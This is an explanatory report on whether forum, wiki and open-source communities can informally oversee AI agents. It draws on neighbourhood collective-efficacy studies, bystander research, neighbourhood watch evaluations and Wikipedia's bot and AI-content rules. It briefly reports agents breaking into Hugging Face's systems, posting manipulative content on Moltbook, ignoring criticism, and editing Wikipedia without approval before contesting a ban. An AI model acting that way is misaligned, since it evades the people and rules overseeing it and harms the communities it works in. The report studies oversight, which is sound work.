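# Can user communities provide informal oversight of AI agents in shared spaces?

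## What informal oversight of an AI agent involves

Informal oversight of AI agents means that ordinary members of a forum, wiki or code project keep the agents within the community's rules, without waiting for a company or regulator to act. Suppose a new account joins a forum for people who repair old radios. In its first week it answers sixty questions, politely and mostly correctly, at all hours and usually within two minutes. One answer tells a beginner to replace a capacitor but doesn't say to discharge it first, although a capacitor can hold a dangerous charge even after the radio is unplugged. A long-standing member reads the answer and begins to suspect that the account is an AI agent. She can ask the account whether it is one, correct the answer, vote it down, report it to the people who run the forum, or do nothing and assume that someone else will deal with it. Accusing the account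 could insult a generous newcomer, and even if she is right, she may have no grounds for complaint because the forum has never decided whether AI agents may post.

According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), AI agents already contribute to the programming site Stack Overflow, Reddit and online course forums, and volunteers on Wikipedia and in matplotlib, an open-source plotting library, have had to decide what to do about the agents working among them.

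### Agents, operators and two kinds of control

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions by itself, such as posting, editing or submitting code. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe it as a model combined with an execution loop and a set of tools, such as a browser or a messaging account. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops. The agent reads a page, picks a next step, carries it out, reads the result and repeats the process. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can change or stop it. Operators choose the agent's goals, instructions and tools, but many rent the underlying model from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. So both an operator and a vendor may be involved in a single forum post, which identifies neither.

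A shared space is a place, online or physical, that many people use and no single user controls. Streets and wikis are both shared spaces, so research on streets can be useful here. Informal social control is what ordinary members do, without official powers, to keep others within shared rules, as when a neighbour tells children to stop spraying paint on a wall. Formal control is enforcement by a body with official powers, such as a platform company, a regulator or the police. Costello, Hawdon and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for social networking sites in *Defending Others Online*. Administrators exercise formal control when they delete hateful posts, and users exercise informal control when they tell the attacker to stop.

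Some groups are much better at this than others. In *Neighborhoods and Violent Crime*, a study of Chicago, Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls (1997) called the difference collective efficacy, meaning trust among the members of a group combined with a shared expectation that they will step in for the common good. In *Collective Efficacy Theory*, Sampson (2006) explains that it requires working trust but not friendship, so members of an online community who barely know each other can have it. He also describes it as specific to a task. A forum whose members are good at calming quarrels may therefore not know what to do about an account that is never rude but sometimes dangerously wrong.

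### Moderators, between the two

Volunteer moderators don't fit neatly into either kind of control. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) describes how paid administrators govern the site as a whole, while a team of volunteers in each topic community (a subreddit) sets its rules, removes posts and bans users. Those powers look official, since a ban takes effect whether or not its target accepts it. But the platform delegates these powers, and they apply only within one community. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (Tran et al., 2024) notes that communities must usually follow platform-level rules as well as their own.

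In other respects moderators are ordinary members. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, describe moderators as having "dual identities" because the same person chats in a thread and polices it. In earlier interviews, moderators had compared themselves to police and governors, but also to team members and "the adult in the room". Many prefer to explain a rule or mediate a dispute before banning anyone. Matias (2019), in *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online*, notes that scholars have variously seen the work as unpaid labour for platforms, civic participation and oligarchy.

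The charge of oligarchy has some basis, because communities seldom elect their moderators and few have any procedure for checking their power. But members still have some influence. Smith and Hill followed 316 subreddits that had gone through a public conflict over moderation. More complaints about moderators were associated with more changes to the rules or the moderating team, whereas the departure of active users had little or no such association. These are correlations in communities selected because they had conflicts, but they suggest that moderators respond to members who speak up. In the radio forum, a moderator can remove an agent's account within minutes of a complaint but has no way to find out who registered it.

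### What members can do

Members have a short list of actions open to them, and the actions differ a good deal in what they accomplish.

| Action | Who can take it | What it can achieve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Any member | Corrects the error for later readers; asks the account to explain itself or change | The agent may never read it |
| Revert | Editors of a wiki; maintainers of a code project | Undoes the damage at once | The agent can make the same change again |
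| Vote down | Members, where the site has voting | Makes a post less visible and registers disapproval | Gives no reason |
| Report | Any member | Brings the post to someone who can remove it | Nothing happens until that person acts |
| Exclude | Moderators | Ends one account's access to one community | The operator can open another account |

Several of these actions can serve as a sanction, meaning a cost for breaking a rule, which may be as light as a critical reply or as heavy as a permanent block. Reverting differs from the others because it works on the content and needs nothing from whoever produced it. Almost any Wikipedia user can revert an edit, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) classes this as crowdsourced moderation, as distinct from moderation by a volunteer team. Schluger and colleagues observe that removal and exclusion also show other members what the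 community will not accept, and so may discourage imitators. All five actions can come too late, since the beginner may already have read the bad advice and started to follow it.

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of replies to insults on Reddit. Between November 2019 and April 2020, the researchers identified 26,298 users who had posted a personal insult and assigned 2,955 of them to receive one calming reply, which the researchers' software posted from ordinary-looking accounts. Over the next week, the users who got a reply were just as likely as the others to insult somebody again. A reply was associated with fewer insults than users' records predicted only among those who had been insulting others often. The offenders were presumably people rather than AI agents, and a single message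 from a stranger is a mild treatment, but the result is a reason not to expect much deterrence from a polite objection. The trial did not measure the value of such replies to other readers.

The importance of voting is easiest to see where it is missing, as on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post and reply to one another. *Form Without Function* (2026) found almost no downvotes there and no sign of agents enforcing community norms. Agents that posted toxic or manipulative material met almost no resistance. This finding cannot show how the same agents would have behaved if they had been downvoted regularly.

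### From noticing to acting

People who have these options may not use them. The standard account of why people fail to act comes from the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who in 1970 divided a bystander's path to helping into five stages and argued that a person can stop at any of them.

1. Notice. The member has to come across the capacitor answer and register that something is off. Arató, Németh and Macaulay (2026), in *To Ignore, to Join in, or to Intervene?*, list distraction and multitasking among the things that get in the way online.
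2. Appraise. She has to judge that the answer is a real problem. Fifty-nine good answers argue against her, and so does the silence of everyone else in the thread. The person at risk is also out of sight, as the victim of online bullying often is.
3. Take responsibility. She has to feel that dealing with it falls to her. The bystander effect, the tendency of a person to be less likely to help when others are present, does much of its damage here, because each reader of a busy forum can assume that another will act.
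4. Choose a response. She needs to know what the options are and to believe that she can use one competently. *Empowering bystanders*, which applies the model to bullying in universities, notes that people hesitate at this point even when they already feel responsible.
5. Intervene. She has to go through with it, and fear of retaliation or embarrassment can still stop her.

Many people who notice a problem may not intervene. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* cites research in which 68% of people noticed online bullying and 10% directly intervened, roughly one for every seven who noticed. The 10% figure may leave out some who helped quietly, for example by reporting the bullying.

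Latané and Darley were writing about emergencies, and oversight of agents needs two things that an emergency does not. The first is a set of rules agreed beforehand. People can see that a man who has collapsed on the pavement is in trouble without consulting a policy, but whether an undisclosed agent that gives good advice is doing anything wrong depends entirely on what the community has decided. The law often won't settle the question. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) separates criminal conduct by AI agents from conduct that is merely unlawful, and both from deviant conduct, which departs from technical or social expectations and may break no formal rule. Much of what annoys a forum or a code project will be deviant in this sense, and members can't appraise such conduct, which is the second stage, unless they have agreed on their expectations in advance.

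Oversight also needs a target that responds. A member's objection can change an agent's conduct only if it reaches the agent or its operator. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared what happened on Moltbook and in five Reddit communities on similar topics after one participant challenged another's comment. The challenged author returned to the exchange in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. The few agents that did return often made a real correction. In a controlled test, a notification alone was not enough, and the agent had to be shown the criticism itself. The researchers attribute the failure to how the site feeds information to agents rather than to what the models can do, and they limit the claim to that one deployment. If they are right, a community's objections could fail because nothing delivers them to the agents.

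### What would count as success

Oversight works to the extent that members find misconduct, stop it and make it less likely to happen again, while wrongly accusing few people. A community could do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, the radio forum might remove every dangerous answer within an hour but see just as many the following month.

The condition about accusations is needed because it conflicts with the other aims. A false positive here is a person whom members take for an agent, or an acceptable post that they take for a violation. Suppose that 1,000 accounts join a site and 100 of them are agents. Members correctly identify 80 of the agents but also suspect one in ten of the 900 people, so 90 of their 170 accusations are false. If they were more cautious, they would accuse fewer people but miss more agents. Hemphill and colleagues faced the same choice when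 they built their insult detector, and they opted for caution. On test comments, it caught only 60% of the insults, but 88% of the comments it flagged were insults. The tolerable rate of false positives depends on how members act on a suspicion, since mistakenly questioning a newcomer causes only brief irritation, while a mistaken ban may lose the community a member.

Stopping an agent in one place does not necessarily make it safer elsewhere. Banning its account better protects beginners on the radio forum, but the same agent may be giving advice about mains wiring on another site, and its operator may not know that anything went wrong. Research on neighbourhoods shows a similar gap. Sampson reports that collective efficacy in Chicago predicted how much violence took place in a neighbourhood, but not how much violence its young residents said they had committed across the city. Sampson allows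 that self-reporting may explain part of this. Still, the plainest reading is that watchful neighbours affect what happens on their street more than they affect how people behave in general.

With agents, the gap is also technical. In 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chocron and colleagues recount that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to trace the agent to its source from the attack traffic. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had a security team that could stop the agent before knowing whose it was, but members of a hobby forum are less equipped to respond. An agent becomes safer everywhere only if whoever runs it or supplies its model makes a change, and a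 community can contribute to that only if its complaint reaches them.

What works with human neighbours may also fail with agents for more basic reasons. Members may be unable to recognise an agent. Agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026), so a sanction may land on the wrong one. They may not tire, and 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents coordinated campaigns on Moltbook capable of producing thousands of posts in minutes. They may feel no shame, a restraint that Costello and colleagues note anonymous people online already escape. The operator may also be absent, in which case *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the agent an "orphan" AI.

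## What neighbourhood studies show about trust and intervention

The claim that trust and a readiness to step in keep a place orderly rests heavily on one study. In 1995 interviewers visited 8,782 Chicago residents at home, in 343 neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people each, and asked them about their neighbours. Sampson, Raudenbush and Earls compared the answers with the amount of violence in each neighbourhood and found less violence where residents trusted one another and expected one another to act, even after accounting for poverty. The finding has held up well as a description of Chicago in 1995, but it is much less certain that trust and intervention caused the difference. Building trust among a forum's members therefore may not improve their oversight of AI agents.

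### Ten questions about the neighbours

The survey measured collective efficacy with two sets of five questions. In the first, on informal social control, residents rated how likely their neighbours were to intervene if, for example, children were spray-painting a local building, a fight broke out in front of the house, or budget cuts threatened the nearest fire station. In the second, on cohesion and trust, residents rated how far they agreed, for example, that their neighbours were trustworthy, were willing to help each other, or did not share the same values. Agreement with the last of these lowered the neighbourhood's score.

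Neighbourhoods that scored high on the trust questions also tended to score high on the intervention questions. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers concluded that both sets reflected the same underlying quality and merged the ten questions into one score. The main findings therefore cannot show whether trust or willingness to intervene would help without the other. The survey also recorded what residents expected to happen, not how often anyone actually intervened, for example by breaking up a fight.

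Any one resident is an unreliable judge of a whole neighbourhood, so the researchers had to separate the neighbourhood's level from the quirks of the people describing it. Their statistical model has three levels (answers, people and neighbourhoods), and it treats each answer as a sum:

*answer = the neighbourhood's level + how far this resident's view departs from it + how readily people agree with this question + random error*

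The researchers also adjusted for 11 characteristics of the respondents. Homeowners, for example, tended to give higher ratings, so a neighbourhood with many of them would otherwise have looked better than it was. People in the same neighbourhood still often disagreed, and only 21% of the variation in perceptions lay between neighbourhoods. Averaging their answers removes much of the effect of this disagreement. The reliability of a neighbourhood's score was 0.80 out of 1 with 20 respondents and 0.91 with 50. Measuring a forum's collective efficacy would probably require asking at least 20 members rather than relying on one moderator's impression.

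### How much less violence

The researchers measured violence in three ways. Residents reported how often fights with weapons, muggings and similar events had happened nearby in the previous six months, and whether anyone in their household had suffered violence in the neighbourhood. The third measure was the number of homicides recorded in 1995, which is valuable because it did not depend on the residents who had rated their neighbours.

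Neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy had less violence on all three measures, after adjustments for disadvantage, residential stability and immigration. The researchers compared neighbourhoods two standard deviations apart in collective efficacy, which is roughly the distance from the edge of the city's bottom sixth to the edge of its top sixth if scores follow a bell curve. In the neighbourhood with more collective efficacy, the model predicted 39.7% fewer homicides, and the odds of violent victimisation were about 30% lower.

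Violence could have lowered collective efficacy, rather than the other way round. People who hear gunshots at night may stay indoors and stop trusting their neighbours, and Chicago neighbourhoods with higher homicide rates between 1988 and 1990 tended to have lower collective efficacy in 1995 (a correlation of −0.55). The researchers therefore added the earlier homicide rate to their models. Collective efficacy still predicted less violence on all three measures. Its link with homicide weakened by about a quarter, which would lower the 39.7% figure to roughly 32%, and its links with the two survey measures barely changed.

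The pattern also appears on single streets, although some criminologists had argued that collective efficacy belongs to large areas and cannot explain why one street is dangerous and the next one quiet. Weisburd, White and Wooditch (2020), in *Does Collective Efficacy Matter at the Micro Geographic Level?*, put similar questions to 3,738 residents of 449 Baltimore streets, each running from one intersection to the next. On the quietest streets, 84% said that people on their block were trustworthy, compared with 49% on streets that were hot spots for both violence and drugs. After adjustment for population, income, litter, businesses and other features, streets that scored one point higher on the five-point scale of collective efficacy had about 25% less crime roughly two years later. The standard deviation between streets was only a third of a point, which corresponds to about 9% less crime.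 The model also did not adjust for crime before the survey, so residents of dangerous streets may simply have learned to expect little of their neighbours. Even with these reservations, the study suggests that the group that matters can be small, perhaps a single subforum on a large site.

### Groups of near-strangers

Chicago neighbourhoods with high collective efficacy also had more ties of friendship and kinship (a correlation of 0.49), more participation in local organisations (0.45) and somewhat better services (0.21). Any of these might have explained the lower violence, so Sampson and colleagues put them all into one model with earlier homicide, disadvantage, stability and immigration. Collective efficacy was by far the strongest predictor of violent crime. They concluded that dense personal ties, organisations and services are not enough by themselves.

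The result supports Sampson's later view that collective efficacy does not depend on friendship. But friendship may still help a group develop it. *Collective Efficacy and Criminal Behavior in Chicago, 1995-2004* (Maxwell, Garner and Skogan, 2011) describes a follow-up analysis of Chicago in which personal ties and organisations predicted collective efficacy but not later homicides.

The link between social ties and collective efficacy was stronger still in Australia. *Collective Efficacy as a Task Specific Process* (Wickes, Hipp and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 4,093 people in 148 Brisbane neighbourhoods and asked separately about three tasks: controlling children, stopping violence and making political demands. A neighbourhood with one standard deviation more social ties had roughly 0.8 standard deviations more collective efficacy for each task, though the link was weakest for violence. This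 suggests that strangers can have collective efficacy but may find it harder to develop.

The Brisbane answers also differed by task more than one would expect from the single Chicago score. The three kinds of collective efficacy correlated at 0.62 to 0.81, and a model that separated them fitted the data much better than one that merged them. Older residents expected more of their neighbours than younger residents did on political demands, but less on violence. After the researchers controlled for social ties, a neighbourhood's general sense of cohesion predicted collective efficacy for controlling children but not for the other two tasks. A friendly forum may therefore be no better than others at dealing with AI agents, and finding out would require asking its members about agents specifically.

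### Disadvantage and turnover

Sampson and colleagues also examined which neighbourhoods had more collective efficacy. Three features accounted for 70% of the differences between neighbourhoods. The most important was concentrated disadvantage, an index built from poverty, unemployment, public assistance and related census figures. Other things being equal, a neighbourhood one standard deviation more disadvantaged than another had 0.58 standard deviations less collective efficacy. Collective efficacy was 0.25 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of residential stability, which reflects how many people own their homes or have stayed in them for five years. It was 0.13 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of immigrant concentration.

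The disadvantage index also rises with the share of Black residents. To check whether race was the real explanation, the researchers repeated the analysis within the 125 neighbourhoods that were more than 75% Black. Poverty and turnover again predicted low collective efficacy, which again predicted violence.

One proposed explanation is that relationships take time to form, so frequent turnover makes it harder for neighbours to build them. Homeowners also have a financial stake in how their street turns out. Poverty is thought to make people feel powerless, so residents of a poor neighbourhood may know each other well and still doubt that acting together would change anything. The figures are partly consistent with this account. When the researchers added collective efficacy to their model of perceived violence, the link between disadvantage and violence shrank by 38%, which suggests that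 poverty does part of its harm by weakening collective efficacy and most of it in other ways.

Later evidence is stronger for disadvantage than for turnover. Hipp and Wickes (2017), in *Violence in Urban Neighborhoods*, used surveys of the 148 Brisbane neighbourhoods from 2007, 2010 and 2012. Neighbourhoods that were one standard deviation more disadvantaged had about 0.21 standard deviations less collective efficacy at the next survey, and poverty in the surrounding area lowered it further. Neither turnover nor a mixture of languages had a significant effect on collective efficacy at the next survey. The language result suggests that the small effect of immigration in Chicago may not be general. In the 2013 study, long residence was associated with more collective efficacy against violence but not for the other two tasks.

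### Did trust and intervention reduce the violence?

Sampson and colleagues stated that they had not proved causation. They surveyed each neighbourhood once, in one city, and inferred informal control from what residents said about each other.

Maxwell and colleagues reproduced every substantive finding from the archived data, after rebuilding the collective efficacy score from its parts because the archive did not include it. They then extended the analysis to other crimes and later years, using police records up to 2004. Neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy in 1995 had consistently fewer homicides and rapes. But they did not have significantly fewer recorded robberies or assaults in 1995, or significantly less of most kinds of property crime in any period. Fewer than half of all the tests were statistically significant.

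Faulty records may be part of the explanation. If residents who look out for each other are also quicker to call the police, more of the crime in their neighbourhood will enter the statistics, which could hide a real benefit. That would affect robbery more than homicide, which the police nearly always learn about. It would not explain why high collective efficacy in 1995 did not lead to faster falls in crime over the next decade, or why homicide and rape fell more slowly in the neighbourhoods where it was highest. Those neighbourhoods may just have had less room to improve.

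The Brisbane surveys allow a tougher test because they show what happened afterwards. Hipp and Wickes did not know how quickly collective efficacy should affect violence, so they tested for an effect within weeks or months, after two or three years, and after five years. None of the three models showed that collective efficacy directly reduced violence. In two of them, neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy had significantly more violence than the model otherwise predicted. Earlier Brisbane research that looked at a single point in time had found the usual association between collective efficacy and lower violence, so the city is not simply an exception to the Chicago pattern.

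Hipp and Wickes did find a possible indirect route from collective efficacy to less violence. Over five years, neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy became less disadvantaged, and less disadvantaged neighbourhoods had less violence later. They suspect that this comes from who moves in and who leaves. If so, it has little to do with residents stopping fights, and gives little support to a forum's plan to have its members challenge AI agents.

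The null result has its own limits. Because the models adjusted for earlier violence, they could detect only new changes, not a benefit established long before 2007. The researchers also recorded only whether residents expected their neighbours to intervene, not whether anyone did, and seeing a neighbour intervene may be what deters offenders.

In *Broken Windows, Informal Social Control, and Crime*, Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach reviewed the wider literature and assessed what each study could show about causes. If trust reduced violence on a street, then the same street would have had more violence with less trust. Nobody can observe the same street under both conditions, so a study needs a convincing comparison. The review found some evidence that informal control reduces crime, and some for the rival "broken windows" theory, in which visible disorder encourages crime both directly and by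 undermining informal control. But there was little consensus, and most studies did not provide strong evidence of causation.

The most relevant evidence for a community that wants to change would come from deliberate attempts to raise collective efficacy. Gearhart and Joseph (2019) report in *Social cohesion, mutual efficacy, and informal social control* that such attempts have had mixed results. On present evidence, collective efficacy is a good indicator of an orderly neighbourhood and a plausible cause of one, but a community that tries to build it may not succeed.

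### Neighbourhood watch

Neighbourhood watch schemes are a more practical test, because people set them up deliberately. Residents agree to look out for suspicious activity and report it to the police. This is more like reporting an account to a moderator than breaking up a fight, since the watchers rely on someone else's powers. The schemes are also common. According to surveys in 2000, over a quarter of households in England and Wales belonged to one, and about 41% of Americans lived in areas that had one.

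*The Effectiveness of Neighborhood Watch* (Bennett, Holloway and Farrington, 2008) reviewed evaluations that measured crime before and after a scheme began, both in its area and in a comparison area. In one Detroit neighbourhood, burglaries fell from 253 to 131, while in the comparison area they fell from 206 to 197. If the Detroit neighbourhood had followed the comparison area's trend, it would have had about 242 burglaries, 1.85 times the actual number. A ratio of 1 would mean that the scheme made no difference. Across the 18 schemes with suitable figures, the average ratio was 1.19 (16% less crime) or 1.36 (26% less), depending on how much weight the larger evaluations receive.

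Results varied widely between schemes. Of the 18 schemes, 15 had a ratio above 1, but only four of these results were statistically significant. In Acton, in London, burglary rose by 37% under a watch scheme while it fell by 28% in the comparison area. On a looser count that uses only percentage change, 19 of 24 schemes did better than their comparison areas. This count leaves out another 19 schemes whose evaluators gave no usable percentages. Ten of those were in a programme across American cities, where one area did better than its comparison, two did worse and seven showed no difference. An earlier review that Bennett and colleagues discuss accepted only four evaluations as rigorous enough and judged neighbourhood watch ineffective.

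It is also unclear why the successful schemes worked. Of the 43 schemes that Bennett and colleagues examined, 30 combined watching with other measures, such as marking valuables or improving locks, which could reduce burglary even if no neighbour kept watch. *Does Neighborhood Watch Reduce Crime* (2017), the US National Crime Prevention Council's summary of the reviewers' earlier work, notes that none of the studies assigned schemes at random and none had enough detail to test why watching might work. The most likely interpretation is that the schemes had a modest benefit.

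Watch schemes can also increase recorded crime because residents report more of it. An online community that asks its members to look out for AI agents should expect the same. A jump in reports could mean that more agents have arrived or that more members are paying attention, and the community can't tell which from the reports alone.

### Which conditions might carry over to online communities

All of these studies were about streets and houses, so applying them to a forum or a code project is reasoning by analogy. The evidence supports the analogy better for some conditions than for others.

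In neighbourhood studies, trust is the factor most consistently associated with lower violence, though it has not been proven to cause it. To challenge an account she suspects, a forum member must trust that others will back her up and will forgive her if she is wrong. The idea that such trust would lead people to challenge AI agents is only an analogy. Trust could even work against oversight, because members may come to trust an agent that has given fifty-nine good answers.

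The evidence on residential stability is mixed even for neighbourhoods, since the findings from Chicago and Brisbane differ. The online equivalent of stability would be a core of regulars who stay for years. By analogy, forum members would find it harder to act together if the active membership changed every few months, and a steady arrival of agent accounts could add to the turnover. Even long-standing members may have less at stake than residents do, because leaving a forum is much easier than moving house.

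There is reasonable evidence that neighbourhoods benefit from outside support. Lack of resources was the strongest predictor of low collective efficacy in Chicago, and Sampson and colleagues warned that self-help is no reason to neglect inequality between neighbourhoods. Watch schemes also need police who act on what residents tell them. Better tools or paid staff might help volunteer moderators as money and services help a neighbourhood, but this is again an inference by analogy.

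Neighbourhood studies offer only weak evidence that clear rules make people more likely to intervene. Sampson and colleagues started from the premise that people are unlikely to step in where the rules are unclear, but did not test it separately. The nearest evidence concerns shared values. On Baltimore's quietest streets, 66% of residents disagreed that people on their block did not share the same values, compared with 47% on the worst streets. Clear rules may well matter more online, since an undisclosed agent is less obviously in the wrong than someone starting a fist fight, but no neighbourhood study tests this directly.

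The importance of visible conduct has the least support and is an assumption even for streets. In Chicago, collective efficacy was associated with fewer rapes, which often happen indoors, but not with significantly fewer robberies, which often happen in the street. The opposite would be expected if neighbours had most influence over what they could see. If visibility does matter, online communities have one advantage, because posts and edits stay visible for much longer than a street fight lasts. However, members still cannot see an agent's private messages, its instructions or what it is doing on other sites.

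## How communities agree on what an AI agent may do

A member who challenges an AI agent can count on support more easily if the community has a written rule she can point to. She is then speaking for the radio forum, and a moderator has a reason to take her side. Without a rule, other members can fairly reply that the account has been helpful and that she is being rude.

Some communities write rules that support members who object to AI-generated content. NixOS's *Discourse LLM Policy*, which covers the forum of a Linux-based operating system, treats a reminder not to post machine-generated text as on topic, just like a reminder not to be rude. LLVM, a project that builds compilers, began drafting an AI policy in 2025 because its maintainers needed help pushing back against unwanted AI-generated contributions. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated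 content*, quotes the editor Hannah Clover, who welcomed a stricter rule because Wikipedians had frowned on such text for a while and the rule made that official.

All of this is testimony from people who wanted a rule and, like the neighbourhood studies, it doesn't show that a rule makes members more likely to step in. There is better evidence that displaying the rules changes how newcomers behave.

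### A notice at the top of the page

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment with r/science, a Reddit community that then had more than 13 million subscribers. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions over about a month in 2016, and a random selection of them carried a notice at the top. The notice, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, welcomed readers, listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice) and mentioned that the community had 1,200 moderators.

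Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, meaning that moderators let the comment stand. The notice raised this by about 8 percentage points, to roughly 61%. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, according to the study's abstract, which NEWS.am reprinted.

Together, these two effects can leave moderators with more comments to remove, even though newcomers behave better on average. Suppose a discussion without the notice attracts 100 comments from newcomers, of which 53 are acceptable and 47 are not. If both averages apply, the same discussion with the notice attracts 170 comments, of which about 104 are acceptable and 66 are not.

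The notice combined information about the rules with a warning about enforcement, so it's unclear from the experiment which of them mattered. Messages without a warning may do less. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated newsfeed. Some messages described social norms, and others encouraged empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Engaging with harmful content is different from writing a comment, so this finding doesn't contradict the r/science result, but it is a reason not to expect every reminder to work as well.

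The effect on AI agents is even harder to predict. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* suggests that newcomers who see the rules feel more confident that their comments will fit in and that they won't be abused. An agent presumably doesn't need that reassurance, and it may never receive the notice. A person who opens a discussion sees whatever is at the top, but an agent may retrieve only the latest comment through a programming interface. If the model does process the rules, the agent might follow them more consistently than a newcomer would, but the 2016 experiment can't settle this because it studied people.

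The operator may read the rules even if the agent doesn't, but operators can misread them. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) describes this problem on a chat network. The network's policies say that a bot may not join a channel without permission from the people who run that channel, and that staff may ban software prone to breaking this rule. People continued to connect agents, and several operators sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't cover their software. Attendees considered naming the offending programs as examples but decided against it, because they believed agents and their operators would see that they weren't on the list and conclude that they were exempt. They chose to clarify the network's FAQ first and to reconsider the policy itself in January 2027.

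### How Wikipedia licenses bots

English Wikipedia had rules for automated accounts long before language-model agents appeared. Its bots do repetitive jobs such as archiving discussions and reverting vandalism. Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task through a five-part process.

1. Request. The operator publicly sets out what the bot will do, how fast it will run and whether a person will supervise it, with links to discussions showing that editors want the job done. The operator must already be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work. One of Wikipedia's requests for bot approval, *DeltaQuadBot 8* (2020), names the operator, gives the editing period as continuous and estimates the number of affected pages as "infinite".
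2. Trial. The Bot Approvals Group consists of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has chosen. One of them normally permits a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. Wikipedia lets every editor comment on the request, including people without an account.
3. Approval. The group approves the task if the bot works properly and there is consensus for what it does. Another volunteer then marks the account as a bot. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
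4. Operation under a named person. The account must be recognisable as a bot, and its user page must identify the operator, who has to repair any damage and answer questions promptly. The operator should not use the bot's account to reply to complaints about it.
5. Revocation. Editors can ask for a re-examination, which may end the approval or add conditions to it. Many bots have a stop button for other editors to use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or has no approval.

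The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. People can get into trouble for driving without one, however well they drive, and having one doesn't entitle them to run anybody over.

This is close to ideal for an ordinary editor who spots a problem, because she knows the rule, knows whom to contact, and may be able to stop the bot herself. But the process starts only if the operator comes forward. An operator who doesn't know about the policy, or wants to avoid it, can create an ordinary account. An agent called TomWikiAssist edited for weeks in early 2026 without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*.

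### Why slow agents escape attention

The bot policy is strict because bots can edit much faster than people, receive less scrutiny for each edit and can cause severe disruption if they go wrong. By convention, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit permission to go faster. Editors who watch for bots therefore have good reason to look at the speed and volume of edits.

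An agent that makes five edits an hour is well below this limit and could pass for an enthusiastic newcomer, but running nonstop it will make 840 edits in a week. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's 2026 guideline on AI-written text, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The bot policy covers slow agents, since automated editing needs approval at almost any speed, but nothing about such an account prompts anybody to ask whether it has approval.

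The process also works only if the operator can describe the task in advance. Wikipedia normally forbids unsupervised bots even to correct spelling, because the right correction depends on context and a bot will sometimes get it wrong. An agent that chooses its own articles and writes its own paragraphs makes decisions that depend on context in almost every edit. Its operator would be unlikely to get approval, and so has little reason to apply.

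### From suspicious articles to a presumption of removal

Wikipedia's editors also tightened their rules for machine-written text that people paste in themselves. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete certain AI-generated articles immediately. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the kinds of evidence that qualified, including leftover chatbot phrases such as "Up to my last training update" and citations of papers that don't exist. In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch, but it did not mention additions to existing articles (quoted in Willison, 2025).

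Editors closed this gap on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

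Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Earlier attempts had failed because the community was divided, but the proposer observed that "cautious optimism" was giving way to "genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Those who took part agreed strongly, but they were a tiny share of the people who edit Wikipedia, so many editors will have learned of the rule only afterwards, if at all.

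The guideline is stricter about when editors may impose sanctions. Signs of style aren't enough, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should also consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has recently edited.

A later rule reduces the work of cleaning up. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a series of contributions without reviewing each one if the contributor has a history of AI use. One of four conditions must hold:

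- administrators have blocked the contributor for using AI;
- the contributor has become inactive;
- the contributor has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up; or
- editors have reached consensus at a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. If the contributor is the only significant author of an article, editors can propose deleting the whole article. If nobody has objected after five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article if they are met.

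Any editor can restore the material, but only after checking the text and its sources and taking responsibility for them, so the work falls to whoever wants to keep the text. Editors will inevitably remove some accurate material this way. They accept this to avoid checking hundreds of edits that the contributor may never have checked.

### Other communities, other rules

Wikipedia's rules on AI vary by language edition. Spanish Wikipedia already prohibited using language models to create or expand articles, but without the same detailed allowances for editing and translation, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*.

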